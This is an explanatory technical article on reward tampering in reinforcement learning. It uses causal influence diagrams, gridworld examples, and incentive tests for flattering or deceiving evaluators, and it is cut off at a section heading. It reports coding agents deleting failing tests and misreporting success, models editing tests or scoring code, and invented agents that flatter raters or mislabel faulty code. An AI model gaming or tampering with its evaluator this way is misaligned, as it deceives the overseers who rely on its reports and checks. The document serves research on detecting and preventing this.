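# Reward tampering and evaluator-targeting incentives in causal models of reinforcement learning agents

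## Rewards, evaluators and causal influence diagrams

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward, and the program, person or other model that judges the behaviour and so determines the reward is called the evaluator. Reward tampering occurs when the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. A related problem arises when the agent does not interfere with the evaluator but learns to give answers that the evaluator will accept as true. Researchers analyse both problems with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, events and rewards.

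A coding agent might get its reward from a reviewer that reads the submitted change, runs the tests and gives a score of 1 or 0. The agent can earn a 1 by writing code that works. It can also earn a 1 by changing the reviewer or what the reviewer sees, for instance by editing the scoring script, or by deleting a failing test and leaving the deletion out of the summary. Or it can earn a 1 without any such tampering, by predicting what this particular reviewer will accept, including what it will accept by mistake.

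Such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session the agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported the integration tests as converted. Other agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. These sessions don't establish the cause of the behaviour, since the agents were not receiving reward at the time.

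### Observed and intended reward

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. Each state yields a reward Rₜ. For the coding agent, the state is everything on the machine that could matter later, including the test files, and an action is an edit or a command. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a policy's expected return is the probability-weighted average of the returns it could produce. A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

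This set-up does not represent the task, so the designers have to assume that the states with high reward are the ones in which the work is done. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and distinguish two rewards. The observed reward, R(Sₜ; Θₜ), is the one the agent receives, where Θₜ is the reward function actually running at time t. The intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ⋆), is the one it would receive if the evaluation tracked the designers' task, where Θ⋆ is the reward function the designers intended.

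Their running example is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The observed reward is the sum of the two counts, each multiplied by its own parameter of +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a parameter by stepping on that parameter's tile. With both parameters at +1, a goal area holding one diamond and two rocks gives an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1. An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

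The same split appears in current experiments on language models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models trained on 1,461 hard programming tasks, and their observed reward came from a leaky test environment plus a small format check. A strict environment ran alongside for auditing only. Its results are the experimenters' best stand-in for the intended reward, though such an environment is often unavailable outside the laboratory.

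The agent also cannot find the gap between observed and intended reward by studying its rewards more closely. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give a short proof in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where they call intended reward "true reward". Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns each state's intended reward into the observed one. In a second world, every intended reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and the corruption function reverses this change before applying the original corruption. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way in both, and whatever intended reward it gains in one it misses in the other. If every such world is possible, each policy's worst-case regret (its largest shortfall in intended reward, across possible worlds, against the best policy for each world) is at least half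 that of the worst policy. For example, a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor, cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. The theorem makes the strong assumption that any corruption is possible, and the paper's positive results all depend on a limit to how many states are corrupt.

### The parts of a causal influence diagram

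Whether an agent can gain by tampering with its evaluator depends on which variables affect which others, and a causal influence diagram shows these relationships. These diagrams derive from the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and from the influence diagrams that decision analysts have drawn since the 1980s to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead draw them to predict what a system trained on some objective will do.

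The diagram is a directed graph without cycles, so no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. It has three kinds of node:

- decision nodes, drawn as squares, for the agent's choices;
- utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises;
- chance nodes, drawn as circles, for everything else.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. A directed path follows the arrows from tail to head. X can affect Z only if a directed path runs from X to Z. Even then, X may have no effect on Z for some choices of the model's probabilities.

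A model adds those numbers to the graph as a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given the nodes with arrows into it. The model gives no distribution for the decision node D because the agent supplies one through its policy, which is a rule for choosing D given the nodes with information links into it. The model and policy together determine the probability of every outcome, and therefore the expected utility. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. When the utility nodes are observed rewards, expected utility is the expected return.

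An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. This can affect variables downstream of X but not those upstream. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism that determines X with another mechanism, rather than with a constant.

### The smallest diagram with an evaluator

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that labels code as correct or faulty. The diagram has four nodes, which are the agent's answer (D), the truth about the code (Y), the evaluator's verdict (E) and the utility (U). The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess about Y, and 0 otherwise. That rule gives the arrows Y → E, E → U and D → U. Y has no direct arrow to U, so the truth affects the reward only through the evaluator.

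In an invented example, the agent has an information link Y → D, so it knows whether the code is correct. The code is correct 70% of the time, and the evaluator passes all correct code but catches only 40% of faulty code. An agent that always tells the truth has an expected utility of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. An agent that always answers "correct" gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and no policy does better. The optimal agent therefore calls code correct even when it knows the code is faulty. Friedl and colleagues call this an evaluation simulator, meaning an agent that answers what the evaluator will judge true instead of what it believes.

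If a soft intervention on E raises the share of faults the evaluator catches to 90%, the expected reward rises to 0.97 for truth-telling and falls to 0.73 for always answering "correct", so the honest policy becomes optimal. The graph is unchanged. Formal tests on the graph alone can therefore rule an incentive out or show that some parameter values would produce it, but they cannot determine whether a given training run has those values.

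So far the agent can copy the evaluator but cannot influence it. If the answer comes with an explanation that the evaluator reads before judging, the diagram gains the arrow D → E and the path D → E → U. A persuasive explanation can then earn reward through this path regardless of the truth. If the agent writes the code instead of labelling it, the arrow between D and Y reverses to D → Y, and honest work earns reward through the path D → Y → E → U.

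This analysis concerns optimal policies, and a trained network is not one. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) concede that the agent's utility is "a kind of fiction" because, after offline training, a deployed system runs a fixed policy and receives no reward. They argue that the fiction is still useful for predicting the system's behaviour, since the system acts as if it were maximising its training reward. That is an empirical claim, and it may not hold for a particular system.

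### Tampering and gaming

Writers use several terms for earning reward by unintended means and disagree about them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses reward hacking and specification gaming interchangeably for an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues also use both terms broadly, for unintended reward however it arises. They reserve reward tampering for improper influence on the reward process itself, and distinguish two types. Reward-function tampering changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains the rule. Input tampering changes the relationship between the reward function's input and the state of the task, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

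Gaming, in the narrow sense that excludes tampering, means exploiting a badly written rule without changing the rule or its inputs. A well-known boat-racing agent did this when it circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, the agent can game the tests by writing their expected outputs into its program, or tamper with them by editing the test files.

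"Wireheading" has the least settled meaning of these terms. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) lists it beside reward tampering as a name for direct manipulation of the reward channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. That paper also gives a practical reason to separate gaming from tampering, which is that better reward specification fixes gaming, whereas tampering calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

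The distinction between reward tampering and reward gaming is less clear than the definitions suggest. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering excludes gaming, yet later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function. The two statements are consistent only if the excluded kind is gaming that leaves the inputs alone. Whether an action is tampering also depends on what the designers assumed. For example, deleting an obsolete test is maintenance if the task calls for it, but tampering if the designers relied on the test staying. In the grid world, visiting the tile marked "user" corrects the reward parameters, and the designers assume the agent will not steer around it. An agent that does so has tampered, even though it altered nothing. A Markov decision process contains no such assumptions, so nobody can identify tampering in one until the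 designers have stated which influences they accept.

Both kinds of behaviour occur in language models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested frontier coding models in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still searched for it in the repository's history or across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. This is gaming, because the tests were unchanged. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models modified the tests or the scoring code. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model trained by the experimenters replaced the checks in its test function with print statements that always pass, but they had deliberately given it write access, which they do not consider typical of production systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic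 General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models rewrote their own reward function less than 1% of the time, after a training curriculum that may not arise naturally. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Origins

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, which they cite in its 2007 version, designed an agent that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. That code includes the utility function, which the machine may change only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*,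 described a problem this rule does not prevent. Their "delusion box" sits between the agent and its environment and lets the agent rewrite its own inputs, including its reward. A reward-maximising agent will set its reward to the maximum of 1 once the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before, where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. At r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds. They note that a Gödel machine would not stop the agent from using the box. The box changes only the utility function's inputs and leaves the function intact. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its reward channel. The 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels then covered faulty sensors, misspecified scores and hijacked channels in one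 formal model. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drew such failures as causal graphs. They later marked that report as superseded by the reward tampering paper, whose first version appeared in 2019. The first incentive diagrams also date from 2019, when Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proved for a single decision how to tell from the graph which variables an agent could gain from observing and which from controlling.

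## Drawing the diagram: where the evaluator goes

Graphical tests for incentives depend on an accurate graph. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) notes that modellers often just assume a causal model without much justification, and that errors in the model can lead to errors in the safety analysis. For reward tampering, most of the difficulty is in modelling the evaluator. The modeller has to decide which parts of the world count as the evaluator, what it observes, and which parts of it the agent can influence.

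### What counts as the evaluator

The usual diagram of a Markov decision process has no node for the evaluator. Each state Sₜ has an arrow to the reward Rₜ, and the function that maps Sₜ to Rₜ serves as the evaluator. This works as long as nothing can change the function. If a program computes the reward on a machine that the agent can write to, the program is part of the world and needs its own node.

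The modeler chooses how finely to divide the world into nodes. In their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues describe a trade-off between representing many details and highlighting the big picture. A single node for "everything on the machine" correctly describes a coding agent's environment, but it puts the code under repair and the script that scores the repair on the same path to the reward. When analyzing tampering, it is worth splitting a node wherever the designers would accept the agent's influence on one part but object to its influence on another.

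A modeller can also leave out some nodes. In reward modelling, a model learns the reward from human feedback. Everitt and colleagues omit this reward model from their diagram for simplicity, since the feedback can connect directly to the reward. They have to include the human's preferences, because those are a common cause of all the feedback, and without them the diagram could not account for the correlation between pieces of feedback.

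### What the evaluator and the agent observe

Arrows into the evaluator show the information available to it, just as information links show the information available to the agent. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for whoever does not observe it directly. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but the developers do not measure sunshine itself. They cannot check an answer about sunshine against the truth, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

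In the same authors' four-node diagram of a code-labelling agent, the arrow Y → E can stand for everything the evaluator learns about the code. Drawing the evidence separately, as Y → test log → E, gives the log its own node, so the modeller has to ask whether the agent can write to the log.

Two parties with the same incoming arrows may still know different things. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human supervisor. Both receive all the data, but the human cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may estimate the shape and distance of objects much better. Their rule for the evaluator's verdict also assumes that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. They call this assumption overly optimistic and note that a fuller diagram would include the evaluator's beliefs.

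It also matters whether the agent and the reward function share an observation. If they do, an agent that falsifies the observation loses information it may need. Everitt and colleagues point out in the reward tampering paper that the agent avoids this loss when the two observations are separate, which strengthens its net incentive to tamper with the reward function's input. For example, if a coding agent has full access to a repository and its reviewer reads only a summary, the agent loses no information by leaving a deleted test out of the summary.

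### What the agent's actions can reach

A diagram should contain a directed path from X to Y exactly when an outside intervention on X could change Y. Whether such a path runs from the agent's actions to the evaluator depends on how the system is set up. Standard reinforcement learning assumes there is no such path. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward.

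The assumption is sometimes justified. Simulators usually keep the reward channel outside the simulated world, and laboratories often keep robots physically away from the machines that compute their rewards. The assumption is weaker when the task involves the evaluator, because an agent that has to talk to its supervisor is more likely to influence the supervisor by accident than one that moves boxes. It is also weaker for an agent that issues high-level instructions, which may reach the feedback mechanism in one step, than for an agent that controls single movements and would need a long and specific sequence. Training entirely on data collected beforehand leaves little or no opportunity to tamper, but Kumar and colleagues expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data and learning from it, which brings the opportunity back.

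### Three points of attack

**The reward parameter.** The observed reward is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ), where Θᴿₜ is the reward function running at time t. Everitt and colleagues let this function change between steps according to the distribution

P(Θᴿₜ₊₁ | Θᴿₜ, Θᴿ⋆, Sₜ, Aₜ).

The next reward function depends on the current one, on the intended one (through the user's corrections), on the state and on the agent's action. The agent can therefore earn reward along paths through the state of the task (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) or through the reward function (A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂). In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer learns to write its own update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

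A reward function usually receives an observation of the state, Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), rather than the state itself. The parameter Θᴼₜ describes how the observation relates to the task-relevant features of the state. The reward is then a function of the history, Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ; Θᴿₜ). Input tampering changes the reward through the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ and leaves the reward function intact.

The restriction to task-relevant features is necessary. If a cleaning robot holds a picture of a tidy room in front of its camera, the camera still records whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state is unchanged, but its relationship to the tidiness of the room has changed. This relationship is also harder to inspect than a reward function, because an engineer can feed a reward function any string of bits and read off the result, whereas the observation function takes a state of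 the world as its input.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to care for others, still uses the distinction between the two kinds of tampering. It classes both a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering.

**The rater's feedback.** When a person or another model supplies the judgement, Kumar and colleagues describe it with two equations. The agent submits a query Kₜ, and the true feedback is Fₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ). What the agent receives is

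F̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Fₜ₊₁),

where c is a corruption function. The state Sₜ₊₁ includes the rater's state of mind and sources of information, and the agent's action has already affected both. The path is Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → F̃ₜ₊₁.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, work out how this affects a standard agent, whose query is always the action it has just taken. They assume that each state s adds a fixed amount c(s) to the rating. An agent that maximises its next rating then chooses the action a with the highest value of δ(s, a) plus the expected value of c(Sₜ₊₁). In an invented example, a personal assistant's honest advice deserves a rating of 0.8 and leads to a state that adds nothing. Flattery deserves 0.3 but leaves the user in a mood that adds 0.6. The observed ratings are 0.8 for honest advice and 0.9 for flattery, so the agent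 flatters.

REALab, the test platform built by Kumar and colleagues, makes this corruption physical by storing the reward as the distance between two blocks in a simulated room. The agent can pick up both blocks. Moving the reference block corrupts the reading permanently, while moving the other corrupts it only until the next reward is written. A standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect.

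Feedback tampering is a form of either reward function tampering or input tampering. The agent tampers with the reward function if it alters the feedback that trains the function or changes a rater's standards, and with the input if it deceives the rater about what happened. Kumar and colleagues add that corrupting a function's output at every step is no different from corrupting the function itself, provided the agent observes the same feedback in both cases. A separate node for the rater is still useful because the remedies differ. File permissions, for example, can protect a scoring script but not a person's opinions.

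### Tampering as a broken assumption

These paths show where influence is possible, but not whether it is improper. The designers assume, openly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and that under those conditions the implemented reward function matches the intended one or comes to match it. Everitt and colleagues represent these conditions as a subset of all state-action pairs. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. The designers also intend the inputs to vary within a certain range. A robot stays within that range when it turns its head and changes its camera's view of the room, but goes outside it when it tapes a picture to the lens.

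A standard Markov decision process has no way to distinguish reward tampering from other behavior. If we combine the task state and the reward function into one larger state, X = (S, Θᴿ), the reward R(S; Θᴿ) becomes a fixed function of X, and every change to Θᴿ is an ordinary transition. The optimal policy stays the same, but tampering is now one more way to reach a high-reward state. Nothing in the model marks part of X as the evaluator or specifies the intended reward. A video game in which stepping on a tile raises the value of the coins could have exactly the same transitions and rewards, even though stepping on the tile would be good play in that game.

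Splitting X back into S and Θᴿ helps, but does not fully separate legitimate correction from tampering. A user's correction may also depend on what the agent does, for instance on whether it goes to the user. Correction and tampering then share the arrow Aₜ → Θᴿₜ₊₁, and only the designers' conditions distinguish them. The corruption function that Everitt and colleagues used in 2017 is even coarser, since it covers both the boat that circles a lagoon and the agent that hijacks its reward channel without distinguishing them.

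### The two gridworlds

Everitt and colleagues built one gridworld for each type of tampering. The one for reward-function tampering, described earlier, has one diamond, two rocks, a user tile and a tile for each reward parameter. The parameters start out wrong, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and visiting the user corrects them. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the user or step on the parameter tiles. The table compares three plans once the objects are in place.

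| Plan | Diamond, rock parameters | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, avoid the tiles | +1, −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and the tiles | −1, +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter | +1, +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

Breaking either condition increases the reward the agent observes. An agent that only avoids the user observes twice the reward of one that does the task. An agent that visits the user and then flips the rock parameter also observes a reward of 3, the highest available.

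An earlier version of this gridworld borrowed a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report that a standard agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by tampering. On a training curve that plots only observed reward, this agent would seem to outperform a non-tampering agent with a redesigned objective, even though it collected far fewer diamonds.

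In the gridworld for input tampering, the agent and the reward function share a view of four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay fixed in the view, so they move with the agent. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four tiles of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still correctly counts the diamonds in the observation, all of which are fake.

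### How the training scheme changes the diagram

In the gridworlds, the agent can alter the reward function directly. Other training schemes put the evaluator elsewhere, and Everitt and colleagues (2019) draw many of these schemes in the same notation.

In reward modelling, the feedback at step i is Fᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θᴴ), where Θᴴ is the human's preferences and G is the process that turns them into feedback. The reward is Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | F₁, …, Fᵢ₋₁), where M is the model trained on the earlier feedback. The preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. The agent's past actions also affect the feedback, so the diagram contains a path from action to feedback to later reward.

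In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent also learns what a human wants while working alongside them, but Θᴴ has an arrow directly to the reward. The agent never sees the reward and has to infer it from the human's actions. It can affect what the human does, but it cannot change the preferences that define its reward.

In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answer does not affect the label it is scored against, so the diagram has no arrow from answer to label. A system that predicts share prices may break this assumption. If traders act on a prediction that a company's shares will be worthless, the company may go bankrupt, and the prediction would then earn full reward. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, and the system now has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

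In debate, two systems argue for different answers and a human decides which one wins. Every path from a system's statements to its reward passes through the human's judgement. The scheme gives the human a strong way to find flaws in an answer, but it does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

### Diagrams that give the wrong incentives

Leaving the evaluator out of the diagram can hide an incentive. In the code-labelling example, 70% of the code is correct. Without the evaluator node, the reward would depend on whether the agent's answer matches the truth. Honest labelling would then earn 1 and always answering "correct" would earn 0.7, so the diagram would imply that the agent is honest. The earlier calculation, which included the evaluator, favoured the dishonest policy.

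A diagram can also omit the feature that makes a design safe. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a diagram of an agent with a safety layer, but notes that the same diagram fits the baseline agent without the layer equally well. Other designs are hard to draw. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that "indifference methods", which aim to make an agent indifferent to events such as a change in its reward function, were much harder to model than expected.

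A dependence missing from the diagram is harder to notice. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender system that might shift its users' opinions to make their clicks more predictable. Their redesign rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, so the new diagram has no path from the recommended posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this path is really absent depends on how the developers obtained the user model. If they trained it on past clicks, as is common, the data already include the effect of recommendations on opinions. A change in how people react to posts would then change the predicted clicks and the policy that training produces. Everitt and colleagues' diagram does not show this dependence, though they do state in the text that the model must predict what the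 user would click with their original opinions. Developers might achieve this by training the model on posts offered individually.

A diagram can reproduce every probability and still have the wrong causes. The appendix to *Agent Incentives* demonstrates this with two pairs of diagrams, illustrated here with invented labels. Suppose an agent's edit D completely determines the setting X of a scoring script, and the reward U copies that setting. The true diagram is D → X → U. A rival diagram has the arrows D → X and D → U, so the reward copies the edit directly. Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy. But if an engineer resets the script by hand, the reward changes in the true model and stays the same in the rival. Only the true diagram shows that the agent gains by controlling the script.

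The other pair differs in the direction of one arrow. Suppose the quality of the code, Y, determines the contents of a test log, X, which the agent reads before it decides. Reversing the arrow to X → Y leaves the probabilities unchanged, because P(Y)P(X | Y) = P(X)P(Y | X). But in the reversed diagram, repairing the code would change neither the log nor the agent's decision, so an analyst using that diagram would wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive to respond to the quality of the code. Both diagrams in each pair satisfy older definitions of a causal influence diagram, so Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to reflect the causal structure of the environment.

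Interventions can expose errors of this kind that observational data alone cannot. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses experiments to build the graph and identify which nodes are decisions, and they suggest running these as thought experiments when real ones are impractical. For a coding agent, an engineer could replace the test log with a false one without changing the code. If the reviewer's verdict changes, the diagram needs a path from the log to the verdict. The engineer can then check whether the agent has permission to write to the log.

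## Testing for an incentive to influence the evaluator

Once the diagram shows which parts of the evaluator the agent can affect, the analyst has to determine whether an optimal agent would gain reward by affecting them. For example, a coding agent may have permission to write to a test log but gain nothing by doing so.

### Value of control

Decision analysts already had a measure of how useful it would be to control a variable. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by choosing X's mechanism itself. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues write this as

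max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g],

where U is the total utility, g is a soft intervention on X, and U_g is the utility under that intervention.

This measure includes variables that the agent cannot affect. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program could not cause this. The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defined incentives this way, and Carey and colleagues argue that the definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Similarly, a coding agent would score higher if the company had hired a more lenient reviewer, but the agent cannot affect that choice because the company made it before the agent acted.

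### The instrumental control incentive

The instrumental control incentive covers only the influence that the agent's own decision can have. Its definition needs a model in which all the randomness sits in separate noise variables, so that every other variable is a fixed function of its parents and its own noise. Let ε be one setting of all the noise. Two hypothetical quantities then have definite values:

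- X_d(ε) is the value X would take if the decision D were d.
- U_{X_d}(ε) is the utility if X took that value while D kept the value the policy actually chose.

The second quantity is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one hypothetical inside another. The switch to d affects the utility only through X, and D's effects by other routes stay the same.

Let pa stand for what the agent observes before deciding. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in the context pa if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

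E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa].

Carey and colleagues spell out the words "some alternative decision d", which Everitt and colleagues leave implicit. The agent has the incentive if its expected utility would change if it could choose its effect on X separately from all the other effects of its decision. The condition must hold for every optimal policy because, if some optimal policy gains nothing through X, the agent does not need X.

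### A plain or a flattering answer

In an invented example, an assistant answers a question and a rater approves or rejects the answer, for a reward of 1 or 0. The assistant can give a plain answer or a flattering one. Flattery moves the rater's mood, M, from neutral to warm. The diagram has the arrows D → M, M → U and D → U, and the rater approves with these probabilities:

| | Neutral mood | Warm mood |
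|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Only two of the four cells can occur. A plain answer leaves the mood neutral and earns 0.70 on average, while a flattering answer warms it and earns 0.85, so the optimal assistant flatters.

Applying the definition means keeping the flattering answer but giving the rater the mood that a plain answer would have left. The expected reward falls from 0.85 to 0.60, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the rater's mood. Without this effect on the rater, the assistant would have no reason to flatter. In a neutral mood, the rater scores the flattering answer 0.10 lower than the plain one, but the change of mood adds 0.25, so the flattering answer's expected reward is 0.15 higher overall.

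However, mood has no value of control in this model. An assistant that could set the rater's mood directly would still earn at most 0.85, which it already gets. The reverse is true of the chess opponent's resignation, which has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, so the incentive can exist even when the optimal agent doesn't act on it. Suppose the rater approves flattering answers in a warm mood with probability 0.65 instead of 0.85. The plain answer is now optimal, at 0.70. If the rater had the warm mood that flattery would have produced, the plain answer would earn 0.80, so there is still an incentive on mood. The optimal assistant leaves the mood alone because flattery lowers the chance of approval by more than the warm mood raises it. An analyst should therefore check the direction of the difference. When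 the expected reward falls, as in the original example, the agent is earning reward through its influence on X. When it rises, the agent would earn more by influencing X differently if it could do so without losing too much reward elsewhere. An assistant that learned to open with a compliment and then give the plain answer might manage this.

The incentive can disappear if the numbers change. Suppose the rater approves plain answers with probability 0.90 in either mood, and the bottom row of the table is unchanged. The plain answer is then optimal, and a warmer mood would not make its approval more likely, so an optimal assistant does not gain from flattery even though flattery can still sway this rater.

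### The graphical test

Analysts seldom have a table of approval probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove a test that needs only the graph. A diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node:

D ⇢ X ⇢ U.

"Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for the diagram produces the incentive.

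The test is sound, meaning it never misses an incentive. If there is no directed path from D to X, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so X_d = X. If there is no directed path from X to a utility node, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases, U_{X_d} = U for every setting of the noise, so the two expectations are equal.

The graphical test is also complete. Every path it flags could carry an incentive, so no test that uses only the graph could be more precise. Everitt and colleagues show this by building a model around any path from D through X to a utility node. Each variable on the path is 0 or 1, and each one after D copies the one before it. Every variable off the path is 0. The utility then equals D, so the only optimal decision is 1, which earns 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would be 0, so the agent has an incentive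 to influence X.

The test for value of control is similar. The analyst first deletes any information link that adds nothing useful to the agent's other observations, then looks for a directed path from X to a utility node. Any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes this one. The two incentives differed in the flattery example only because of the particular numbers used.

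### What a path leaves open

If the diagram is correct, a missing path rules out the incentive for every possible set of probabilities, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The rater who approves plain answers 90% of the time has the same diagram as the rater in the table, yet only one of them gives the assistant a reason to flatter. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal. The test also doesn't measure the incentive's strength, so it doesn't distinguish a path worth 0.25 in reward from one worth 0.001.

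An agent can affect a variable that it has no incentive to influence. Suppose regular flattery also makes the rater overconfident, and overconfidence has no influence on approval. The assistant then has no incentive to make the rater overconfident, but it will do so as a side effect of flattering.

Carey and colleagues also warn that if one variable is a proxy for another, an incentive on the first can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on the second. For example, designers might replace the rater's approval with an automatic politeness score, so that no path runs from the rater's mood to the reward. But if the phrases that score as polite also improve the rater's mood, the assistant will keep using them.

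### Both kinds of tampering

The theorem covers only diagrams with a single decision, but the diagrams for reward tampering contain several. Everitt and colleagues note that choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision. Another option is to fix the policy for the later actions, which turns their decision nodes into chance nodes and leaves only the first action to analyse.

With the later actions fixed, both kinds of tampering pass the test, through the path A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂ for the reward function and A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ for its input. An agent may therefore have an incentive to tamper with either. One exception in the reward tampering paper is a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, since no change to it could earn the agent more. In the gridworld for reward-function tampering, the agent does have an incentive to tamper, because doing so raises the observed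 reward from 1 to 3 per step.

The state of the task also passes the test, through A₁ → S₂ → R₂. It has to, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to do the work. The test therefore can't separate proper from improper influence. An analyst can list every variable on a path from the decision to the reward, then mark those the designers did not mean the agent to influence.

If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, then according to the reward tampering paper, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a robot with a camera that only it uses has a reason to wipe the lens but no reason to cover it. If the reward function also uses the camera's image, another path leads from the image to the reward without passing through the robot's decisions, and covering the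 lens may increase the reward.

### When a shared observation restrains tampering

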